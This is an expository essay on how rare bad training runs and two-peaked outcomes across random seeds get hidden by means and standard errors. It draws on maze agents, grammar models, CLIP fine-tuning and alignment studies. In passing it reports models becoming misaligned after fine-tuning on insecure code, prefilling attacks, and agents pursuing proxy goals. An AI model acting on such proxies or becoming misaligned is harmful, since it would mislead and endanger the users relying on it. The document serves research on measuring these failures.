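Some training procedures produce a model that generalizes badly only once in hundreds of runs, and the only way to find this out is to repeat the training hundreds of times with different seeds. When researchers did this with small models, sometimes a single run behaved unlike all the others, and sometimes the runs split into two large groups, only one of which generalized well. Alignment studies of language models typically use one to five seeds, so they could easily miss a rare failure.

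### A thousand maze agents

Besides the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents generally went for the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated this experiment with more than 1,000 agents.

They first simplified the setup. The original agents saw a shrunken image of the maze in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, which made the preference for the gem hard to interpret. The new version had small mazes without dead ends and objects in pure colors. It also cut the training time for one agent from 40 GPU hours to about 40 minutes. At the original speed, 1,000 agents would have taken 40,000 GPU hours.

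The researchers trained 100 agents in each of several setups and 512 in another. Agents in the same setup differed only in their seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. The researchers tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded how many steps it took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, and an agent that moved at random needed 96.

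They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object sometimes crosses the other on the way, so even an agent with a complete preference would score below 100%. To find a baseline, they tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as full preference.

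In the first 100 runs, most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference but still moved through the maze efficiently. With a green line in place of the red one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The proposed explanation is that agents find objects through a particular color channel. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the green grid can also find a green line or a yellow gem, but a pure red line does not stand out there. Relying on either grid earns the same reward in training, and the seed affects which one an agent learns to use.

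Tests on black backgrounds partly support this. When agents trained on the yellow line chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both grids. An agent's preference for green over red explained 56% of the variance in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. But agents trained on a red line could only have used the red grid, so the researchers expected them to follow a yellow line rather than go for a red gem. About half went for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

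These agents also show how much the choice of test matters. Most runs made the same choice when tested with the red line, and an ensemble would probably have made it too, but the same runs disagreed when tested with the green line.

### One agent in 512

In the largest experiment, 512 agents learned to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so there were more ways to learn the task. The researchers tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who checked only whether it could get through the maze would not have noticed this preference.

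It is debatable whether this is a failure, since the gem had the right color and the yellow line had the right shape. But it shows that a training procedure can produce hundreds of agents that behave one way and a single competent agent that behaves differently.

The preference was real, since with 1,000 mazes per test the standard error of a preference score is at most 1.6 percentage points. The rarity of such agents is much less certain, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for outliers after collecting the data. They had 22 measurements for each agent (a preference and an episode length for each pair of objects) and searched them by sorting, clustering and outlier detection. Up to 44 of the 512 agents would have the highest or lowest value on some measurement even if no agent were unusual. They dismiss one of their finds, Agent-6406, as a statistical artifact. It appeared to prefer cyan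 to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but all these preferences were close to even.

"One in 512" therefore describes a pattern they noticed in the data. To estimate the rate of a particular failure, they would have to define it first, then train a new set of agents.

Unusual agents were not always worse. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when each of the two lines appeared in only one grid. But Agent-2505 had no color preference and was highly capable in every test, so it arguably generalized better than most.

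All these agents were trained from scratch with different starting weights. The models in a weight average start from one shared checkpoint, which might make such outliers less common, but the maze experiments cannot show how large any such effect would be.

### Two outcomes from one CLIP checkpoint

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks from a shared checkpoint to judge whether two objects in an image were the same or different. The objects were random squiggles, handwritten characters, colored and textured shapes, or photographs of real things. They fine-tuned each network on one kind of object and tested it on all four, where guessing would score 50%.

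For each combination of network and training set, they chose the training settings that worked best on familiar objects and then ran five seeds. Two combinations that started from CLIP checkpoints generalized especially well, but not with every seed:

| Network and training objects | Median accuracy on the three unfamiliar sets (%) | Seeds that did much worse on all three |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, squiggles | 97.7, 99.1 and 96.7 | 1 of 5 |
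| CLIP ResNet-50, handwritten characters | 82.1, 92.8 and 91.8 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's main table gives only the medians, though a footnote and an appendix describe the seeds. The median of five scores is the third highest, so the two lowest cannot affect it however bad they are. A reader of the main table would conclude that the first network reliably learns a general concept of sameness, although one of its five runs did not.

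Five runs are too few to establish the shape of a distribution. However, the same seeds did badly on three different test sets of 6,400 images each, so an unlucky choice of test images probably doesn't explain the poor results. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of the training examples, which they describe as the only randomness in these runs. But they added a new final layer to each network, and unless they fixed its starting weights, the seed would have changed those too.

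A linear classifier trained on the frozen ViT-B/16 checkpoint's output for squiggles averaged 53.2% accuracy on the other objects, little better than guessing. The checkpoint therefore did not supply the general solution in an easily usable form. Full fine-tuning had to develop it, and did so in four of five runs.

### When scores form two peaks

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used enough seeds to see the whole distribution of scores. They studied emergent capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly when models reach a certain size. Their explanation is that a model of a given size either learns the skill or does not, partly by chance, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

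In one experiment, researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes the scores formed two peaks, one for runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one for runs that had not. As the models grew, the most common score (the mode) jumped abruptly from low to high. The mean rose more smoothly, and the share of runs that scored above 20% mostly did too.

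Invented numbers show how these statistics can disagree. Suppose that unsuccessful runs score 0 and that successful runs of a given size all score about the same:

| Model size | Successful runs (%) | Score of successful runs | Mean of all runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Medium | 60 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| Large | 45 | 75 | 34 | 0 |

Between the small and medium models, the most common score jumps by 60 points but the mean rises by only 16. Between the medium and large models, the mean hardly changes, even though runs fail more often and successful runs score higher. Zhao and colleagues found a real case like this in a counting task. Over a range of widths, wider models had lower mean accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, even as the mean accuracy of the successful runs kept rising.

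The two peaks also appeared in the loss, which changes continuously, so they are probably not just an artifact of scoring answers as right or wrong.

#### Two rules of grammar

Another experiment, like HANS, separates two rules that both fit the training data. Models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" In every training question, moving the first auxiliary verb gave the same result as moving the main auxiliary. The test used sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question. A model that moves the main auxiliary scores 100% on this test, and one that moves the first auxiliary scores 0%. Both kinds of model score close to 100% on familiar sentences.

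The researchers trained 80 models from scratch in each setting, each with a different random seed. They also had the models copy ordinary statements and varied what share of these had a structure that encourages the right rule. When 90% did, most three-layer models scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 30% of the six-layer models had scored 0% and the rest 100%, their mean would also have been 70%, although no model would have scored near that. Some runs still learned the proxy when every copied statement encouraged the right rule.

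Whether retraining produces two different outcomes can depend on the type of network. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a similar task that models could solve by counting or by a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older type of language network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers, the type used in current language models, learned different rules depending on the seed and training settings.

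#### A partly erased language model

Zhao and colleagues also tried a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training it on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They used 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they could not produce answers in the right format. With 10%, the runs formed two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around or above that level.

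At 10%, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), but that of the ordinary training loss had only one, so a developer watching the training loss would have missed the split. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached the guessing level at 10%, so increasing the model's size removed the bad group here, whereas adding layers produced one in the grammar experiment. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves much more of the pretrained model intact, so its runs may split less often.

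### Noise, second modes and outliers

These studies contain three patterns that are easy to confuse. Ordinary noise is a single cluster of scores with some spread. A second mode is another cluster containing a substantial share of runs, like the runs that learned the wrong rule of grammar. A rare outlier, such as Agent-439, lies far from all the other runs. The 100 BERT runs had a second mode of 12 runs and a good deal of variation within each cluster.

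The variance alone doesn't show whether scores differ across all the runs or one run did much worse than the rest. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports that accuracy on one language task had a variance of 18.2 over five seeds, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Five scores spread around a mean could produce this variance, but so could four equal scores and a fifth about ten points lower.

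Some outliers are easy to find. Two of the 50 pretraining runs in *PolyPythias* had unusual accuracy on ordinary tasks, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. A developer would probably notice such a run and discard it. Agent-439 is more worrying because only a test with the right pair of objects revealed it.

The distinction also affects how much averaging can help. Suppose that bad runs all give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, good runs all give the right one, and an ensemble of five takes a majority vote. The ensemble fails if at least three of its members are bad:

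| Share of runs that are bad | Chance that the ensemble of five fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 512 | about 1 in 13 million |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 68.3% |

If bad runs are as rare as Agent-439, a developer who ships a single run has a 1-in-512 chance of shipping a bad one. Voting across runs almost eliminates that risk, which is the strongest argument for averaging in this setting. Voting helps only a little when bad runs are as common as the second mode in the CLIP ResNet-50 runs, and it makes failure more likely when most runs are bad.

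The calculation covers only ensembles. A weight average may also dilute one bad member if that member lies in the same basin as the others.

### How few seeds alignment studies use

Recent studies of language models that measure something related to alignment used far fewer seeds than the maze and grammar experiments. Domingues and colleagues used one, Schreiber and Goldstein used two, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* used three, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* used five.

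Comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models that itself uses three seeds. It summarizes the direction of a bias partly by a majority vote among the three, which leaves out a seed that goes the other way. Pretraining costs far more, and *PolyPythias* stopped at 410 million parameters for that reason. *PolyPythias* cites an earlier group that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter Llama models with different seeds but did not release the intermediate checkpoints.

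Researchers also tend to use their compute to cover more settings. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested how training data with different mixtures of political views affect a model's own answers. To check the effect of the seed, it used three seeds for each of 165 combinations (three base models, five sequences of training stages and eleven mixtures). It found that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. This is useful for understanding ordinary noise, but three runs per combination provide little evidence about rare outliers.

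Cost is less of an obstacle for smaller models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen models that became misaligned after training on bad advice would be cheap enough to fine-tune many times. Insecure code would be a less suitable dataset for this, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that it consistently caused misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning before misalignment appears, and they looked for the last saved checkpoint with no significant loss of alignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one of their two seeds and step 12 with the other. A developer who tested only the first seed and chose step 24 would have stopped too late in a run with the second.

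#### Many checkpoints from one pretraining run

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, compared checkpoints saved at different times during a single pretraining run. In one test, they showed the model sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum with a different answer. A model that follows the proxy continues the sequence and answers 4. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks were stable throughout.

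Emergent misalignment varied similarly. The same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer. The researchers averaged their results over four seeds, so seed noise is less likely to explain the differences. They also gave two checkpoints the same general assistant training, then tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The checkpoint selected for good generalization scored 53% for robustness, and the one selected for poor generalization scored 21%.

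Wen and colleagues averaged the weights of five checkpoints, which reduced the swings on the test with sums but did not eliminate them. Members fine-tuned from a single checkpoint have even less protection from these swings, because they all start from whatever state the model was in when the developer saved it.

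## What a mean over seeds hides, and what to report instead

Training five seeds without seeing a bad run is weak evidence that bad runs are rare. The usual report, a mean with a standard error, makes this easy to miss.

### The odds of seeing a rare failure

If a fraction r of runs fail, the chance that n independent runs include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a failure affects one seed in 500, there is a 1.0% chance that at least one of five seeds will show it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 seeds (ln 0.05 / ln 0.998).

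The same formula shows how much a clean result rules out. If all n runs succeed, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs this is 45%. If almost half of all runs failed, researchers who trained five would still see no failures about one time in 20.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-500 failure (%) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-20 failure (%) | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (%) |
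|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 95 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 14 | 63 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 23 | 45 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 64 | 14 |
| 100 | 18 | 99 | 3 |
| 500 | 63 | nearly 100 | 0.6 |
| 1,500 | 95 | nearly 100 | 0.2 |

These odds hold only if researchers recognize a failing model when they train one, which requires the right test. Agent-439, for example, looked normal except with certain pairs of objects.

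The mean can also hide a rare failure that is in the sample, because one bad run among hundreds barely changes it. Suppose that one run in 500 scores 0 and the others score 0.9. The mean of all 500 is 0.8982, only 0.0018 lower than it would be without the bad run. If five runs happened to include the bad one, their mean would be 0.72 and someone would probably investigate, but a sample that small usually misses it.

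### Why standard errors do not help

The standard deviation, s, measures how much runs differ from one another. The standard error, s/√n, measures how uncertain the mean is. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) makes this distinction and suggests reporting both where appropriate.

In the example with 500 runs, the standard deviation is 0.040 and the standard error is 0.0018. A paper would report 0.898 ± 0.002, which looks very reliable. With 50,000 runs, of which 100 failed, the standard error would be ten times smaller, although a new run would be just as likely to fail. If researchers do five runs and all are good, the standard error reflects only the ordinary noise among good runs.

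As with the variance, very different sets of runs can have the same standard error. Eight runs with a mean of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.10 could be seven runs at 0.8 and one at 0, or four at 0.96 and four at 0.44.

A 95% confidence interval is wider than one standard error but has the same purpose. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard version as the mean plus or minus t × s/√n. The multiplier t is 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and close to 1.96 for very large samples. Using 1.96 with three runs makes the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The formula also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when a few runs fail badly.

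Patterson and colleagues ran DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on a navigation task called PuddleWorld, and about 5% of runs did very badly. A sample of ten runs would include none of these about 60% of the time, and the sample in the paper's example included none. That sample overestimated the average performance and underestimated the variation. Four of the confidence intervals they tried did not contain their best estimate of the true mean, which was based on 250 runs. An interval that makes fewer assumptions did contain it, but covered most of the possible range.

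They found that about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation in this example. But 20 runs would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of runs about 36% of the time, so 20 is not a safe general rule, even for failures this common.

Some summaries leave out bad runs by design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle 50% of scores, because outliers affect it less. This makes sense for combining results from many games, some of which are trivial or nearly impossible. But if the scores are repeated runs on one task, up to a quarter of the runs can fail completely and be left out of the average. Patterson and colleagues object to this use. In one of their tasks, a few DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every episode, and excluding those agents would hide a real weakness of the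 algorithm.

### A typical study of goal misgeneralization

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents to control a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner was a proxy for going to the cheese. They varied the share of training levels with the cheese somewhere else, and tested the agents on levels of that kind.

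Their theory concerns a closely related problem with averages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only one training level in 500 separates the two goals, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.002 in average reward. Training for average reward therefore barely penalizes the proxy. The alternative is to minimize the agent's largest expected regret. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best possible reward. An adversary chooses the levels, so if the agent follows the proxy, it can be given levels where the proxy fails.

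The experiments mostly supported this. In the corner maze, agents given standard training on random levels followed the proxy unless at least about 10% of those levels had the cheese outside the corner. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels did.

The main plots show the mean reward over several seeds, with a shaded band of one standard error. There were eight seeds for the corner maze and three for a test of longer training. If eight scores follow a bell curve, the band contains the true mean only about 65% of the time. Even if all eight agents learned the intended goal, up to 31% of new agents might fail to learn it.

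Besides this average, the paper plots reward on ordinary levels, which shows that the agents could still navigate, and reward for reaching the corner, which shows that many of the failing agents were following the proxy and not just lost. It also has heat maps of how well an agent does with the cheese in each position, which reveal blind spots where an otherwise capable agent fails. But the first two are also means over seeds, and the heat maps cover only the first of the eight seeds, so none of them shows how the eight runs differed. An intermediate mean reward, for instance, could arise because every agent sometimes follows the proxy, or because some agents always follow it and others never do. A wide band would suggest the second without confirming it.

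This makes the plots poor evidence about rare bad seeds, but it does not undermine the paper's conclusion, which is about which training method works better on average. Better evidence would take a lot of compute. One run took about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU with standard training and 80 minutes with a regret-based method, so 1,500 runs of one method at one setting would take 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours. All the main experiments together took 1,200 GPU hours. Plotting the eight existing scores separately would take almost no extra work.

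### Bad runs inside an averaged model

If a developer ships the model from a single run, the mean over seeds mostly describes other models, and people may end up using the model from the one bad run.

If the developer ships an averaged model, the bad run's behavior may really be gone, as happened to most planted rules that only one BERT model had learned. The developer can check this by testing the averaged model, since that is what people will use. But a good result is not evidence that the members are good. If the developer later ships or further fine-tunes a member, that model needs its own test, and so does a new average made from new seeds.

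Averaging also makes it more likely that a bad run is involved. If one run in 500 is bad, a ten-run average has a 2.0% chance of including at least one, compared with 0.2% for a single run, but each run in the average has only a tenth of the weight. If the damage were proportional to that weight, the expected damage would be the same in both cases, but averaging would replace a rare severe failure with a more common mild one. Averaging reduces the expected damage if the bad behavior disappears once its weight is small enough, and increases it if the bad run's parameters are incompatible with the others.

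The wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita, where leaving out bad runs raised the weight average of Ramé and colleagues from 48.9% to 50.5%, seem to be a case of poor fit. Their other results help to explain why:

| Model | Final layer starts from random weights (%) | Final layer trained first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One selected run | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Weight average of all 20 runs | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| Weight average of selected runs | 50.5 | 51.6 |
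| Ensemble of all 20 runs | 51.0 | 50.8 |

With random starting weights, the ensemble contained the same bad runs and still scored 51.0%. This suggests that those runs hurt the weight average mainly because their weights were incompatible with the other runs' weights, and less because their predictions were bad. Training the final layer first, which keeps the runs closer together, almost eliminated the benefit of selection.

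Selecting which runs to average does not always help, either. With random starting weights, averaging all 20 runs beat averaging only the selected ones by 0.9 points on PACS and 0.5 on OfficeHome, two other image collections in DomainBed. These runs also differed in their training settings, so they are not examples of a rare bad seed.

#### Why ordinary selection misses some failures

The greedy procedure selects runs only by their performance on held-out images from the same sources as the training images. This can catch runs that trained poorly or whose weights do not average well with the others.

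Selecting runs by ordinary accuracy cannot catch a run that does well on familiar images but relies on a proxy, because the proxy gives the right answers on those images. The 100 BERT runs, for example, had nearly equal ordinary scores but handled swapped sentences very differently. Selection can even favor a proxy, as it would tend to do with BERT's constituent rule.

Researchers could select by accuracy on unfamiliar inputs instead. They would then need a separate set of unfamiliar inputs for the final test, or the selected average would look better than it is.

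### Other ways to report the same runs

Most alternatives to the mean use scores that researchers already have. Their main limitation is that claims about rare failures require many runs, whichever statistic is used.

**Plotting every run** is the simplest improvement. Patterson and colleagues plot 30 agents learning a maze as separate lines, with the mean drawn over them, and Zhao and colleagues plot one dot for each of 80 seeds. Readers can then see outliers and two-peaked results without the researchers having to look for them. With hundreds of runs, a histogram is easier to read. Plotting every run only takes more space on the page, but it cannot show a kind of result that none of the trained runs produced.

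**The worst run.** The lowest score is easy to understand, but it depends on how many runs there are. If scores vary continuously, the chance that a new run does worse than the worst of n earlier ones is

1/(n + 1)

With five runs, the chance that a new run does worse than all of them is one in six. Researchers who train more seeds also tend to report a lower worst score, so they should always give the number of runs. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of runs do no worse than the worst one observed, they need 59 runs. To cover 99% of runs with the same confidence, they need 299.

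**Quantiles.** The 5th percentile is the score that 5% of runs fall below. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is a common measure of spread, but it cuts off the tails, as *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) points out. A quantile from a few runs is uncertain. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which widen the observed range to allow for this, and use 50 runs to estimate a range that should contain 90% of agents, with 95% confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval does not shrink to zero as the number of runs grows.

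**Conditional value at risk.** This measure comes from finance and is the mean of the worst runs. For a chosen fraction α,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where X is a run's score and VaR_α(X) is the score at the α quantile. Chan and colleagues apply it to the final scores of all training runs and call the result "risk across runs". It uses more of the data than the worst run alone and shows how bad the tail is, which a quantile does not. However, with five runs and α = 5%, the "worst 5%" is less than one run, so the measure is no more informative than the worst score.

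It also matters whether the worst cases are training runs or episodes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses the interquartile range to compare training runs, and applies conditional value at risk to repeated episodes of a trained agent. Its conditional value at risk therefore measures how bad an agent's worst episodes are, but not how bad the worst agent is.

**The share of runs past a threshold.** If researchers decide in advance what counts as failure, they can report how many runs failed, with a confidence interval. "0 of 5 runs failed (95% upper limit 45%)" is much harder to misread than a mean of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 20% accuracy. The choice of threshold can affect the result, especially if researchers make it after seeing the scores. A performance profile avoids that choice by plotting the share of runs above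 every possible threshold τ:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / n

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends such profiles for scores combined across tasks. A rare failure on one task would be easier to see in a separate profile for that task.

The following table applies these summaries to the earlier example, where one run scores 0 and the other 499 score very close to 0.9.

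| Summary of the 500 runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.898 |
| Median or interquartile mean | 0.90 |
| Interquartile range | close to 0 |
| 5th percentile | 0.90 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of runs | 0.86 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of runs | 0.72 |
| Worst run | 0 |
| Share of runs below 0.5 | 0.2% |

Only the last four show that anything is wrong, and the mean of the worst 5% shows it only faintly. In a typical sample of five runs from the same procedure, none of the four would show it.

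### Disagreement on individual inputs

Two runs with the same score can give different answers, so some researchers compare runs input by input. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* defines two measures for a pair of runs, A and B, on N inputs:

consistency = N(A and B give the same answer) / N

correct-consistency = N(A and B both give the correct answer) / N

For each task, the study averaged both measures over the ten possible pairs of its five RoBERTa-large runs. Subtracting the second measure from the first gives the share of inputs where two runs give the same wrong answer, which is what matters for averaging. Two tasks, both with only two possible answers per question, show how much this can vary:

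| | BoolQ (%) | MultiRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 85.1 | 79.0 |
| Consistency | 94.8 | 76.2 |
| Correct-consistency | 82.4 | 67.1 |
| Same wrong answer | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Share of a run's errors that another run also makes | 83 | 43 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the runs look very stable, but they share most of their errors, so averaging could correct few of them. The MultiRC runs disagree much more, so averaging could help more there. High consistency is therefore good for reproducibility, but it can also mean that averaging will fix few errors.

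Plain consistency needs no labels, so researchers can easily measure it on large numbers of unfamiliar inputs. It can also help them find an odd run. If 19 of 20 runs agree on an input and one does not, 90% of pairs still agree, so it is better to report how often each run departs from the majority. The odd run may be the better one, though, and checking that requires labels.

### A proxy that every run shares

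None of these summaries helps if the test does not separate the proxy from the intended rule. If every agent in CoinRun learns to go right and every test level has the coin at the right-hand end, even the worst run scores well, no run falls below the threshold, and a plot of the individual scores shows a tight cluster at the top.

Every run scores badly on levels with the coin elsewhere, so the mean shows the problem as clearly as the worst run does, and three seeds may be enough. When runs share a proxy, choosing the right test matters far more than picking the right statistic or training more seeds.

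As in the theory, disagreement between runs cannot reveal a shared proxy, even on the right inputs. Two of the ColoredMNIST runs that scored about 10% must agree on at least 79% of the images, because with only two possible labels, runs that are both wrong give the same answer. A researcher without the correct labels would therefore see fairly stable predictions. Correct-consistency would be very low, but only because it uses the labels, and accuracy would also reveal the problem.

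Researchers who suspect a particular proxy can measure it directly, as the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues does with the reward for reaching the corner. Reporting this reward for each run would show whether all the agents follow the proxy or only one does. This still requires levels where the two goals lead to different behavior, and it only works for a proxy that someone has already thought of.

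### When a mean is enough

Researchers often want to know which of two training methods is better, and the quality of a particular model is a separate question. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) treats each run's performance as a random draw and compares two algorithms by the difference between their means, ε = μ₁ − μ₂. If both have a standard deviation of σ, the usual approximation for the number of runs per method is

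n ≈ 16 × (σ/ε)²

If the difference between two methods is as large as the standard deviation across runs, 16 runs of each method give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the difference is half as large, the same chance requires 64 runs of each.

Comparing rare failures takes far more runs. Researchers would need nearly 12,000 runs of each method to show, with the same reliability, that one fails in one run in 250 and the other in one run in 500. Few could do that many runs with language models, so requiring tail statistics in every comparison would mostly produce estimates too uncertain to use.

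Even when researchers compare only means, identifying the best algorithm across a set of tasks can take hundreds or thousands of seeds if no algorithm is best on all of them, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning benchmarks.

Means are also more stable than extremes. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of five runs varies about 50% more from one set of five to the next than their mean does. A ranking of methods by their worst run would therefore change more often by chance. Patterson and colleagues consider it sensible to report only the mean when most of the variation comes from a highly random environment, but less sensible when every agent needs to behave reasonably.

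The mean is a reasonable guide if a bad run does only as much harm as its low score suggests. In the example, a score of 0 counts as 0.9 worse than a normal run. If the bad run gives dangerous advice to many users, the real harm could be thousands of times greater, a difference the test's scale can't represent. The method with the best typical run may also not be the safest, since Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

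Printing all five scores from a five-seed study takes about as much room as printing a mean and a standard error, and readers can calculate the mean from them. If the researchers also average the models, they can report the averaged model's score next to its members' scores, preferably on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
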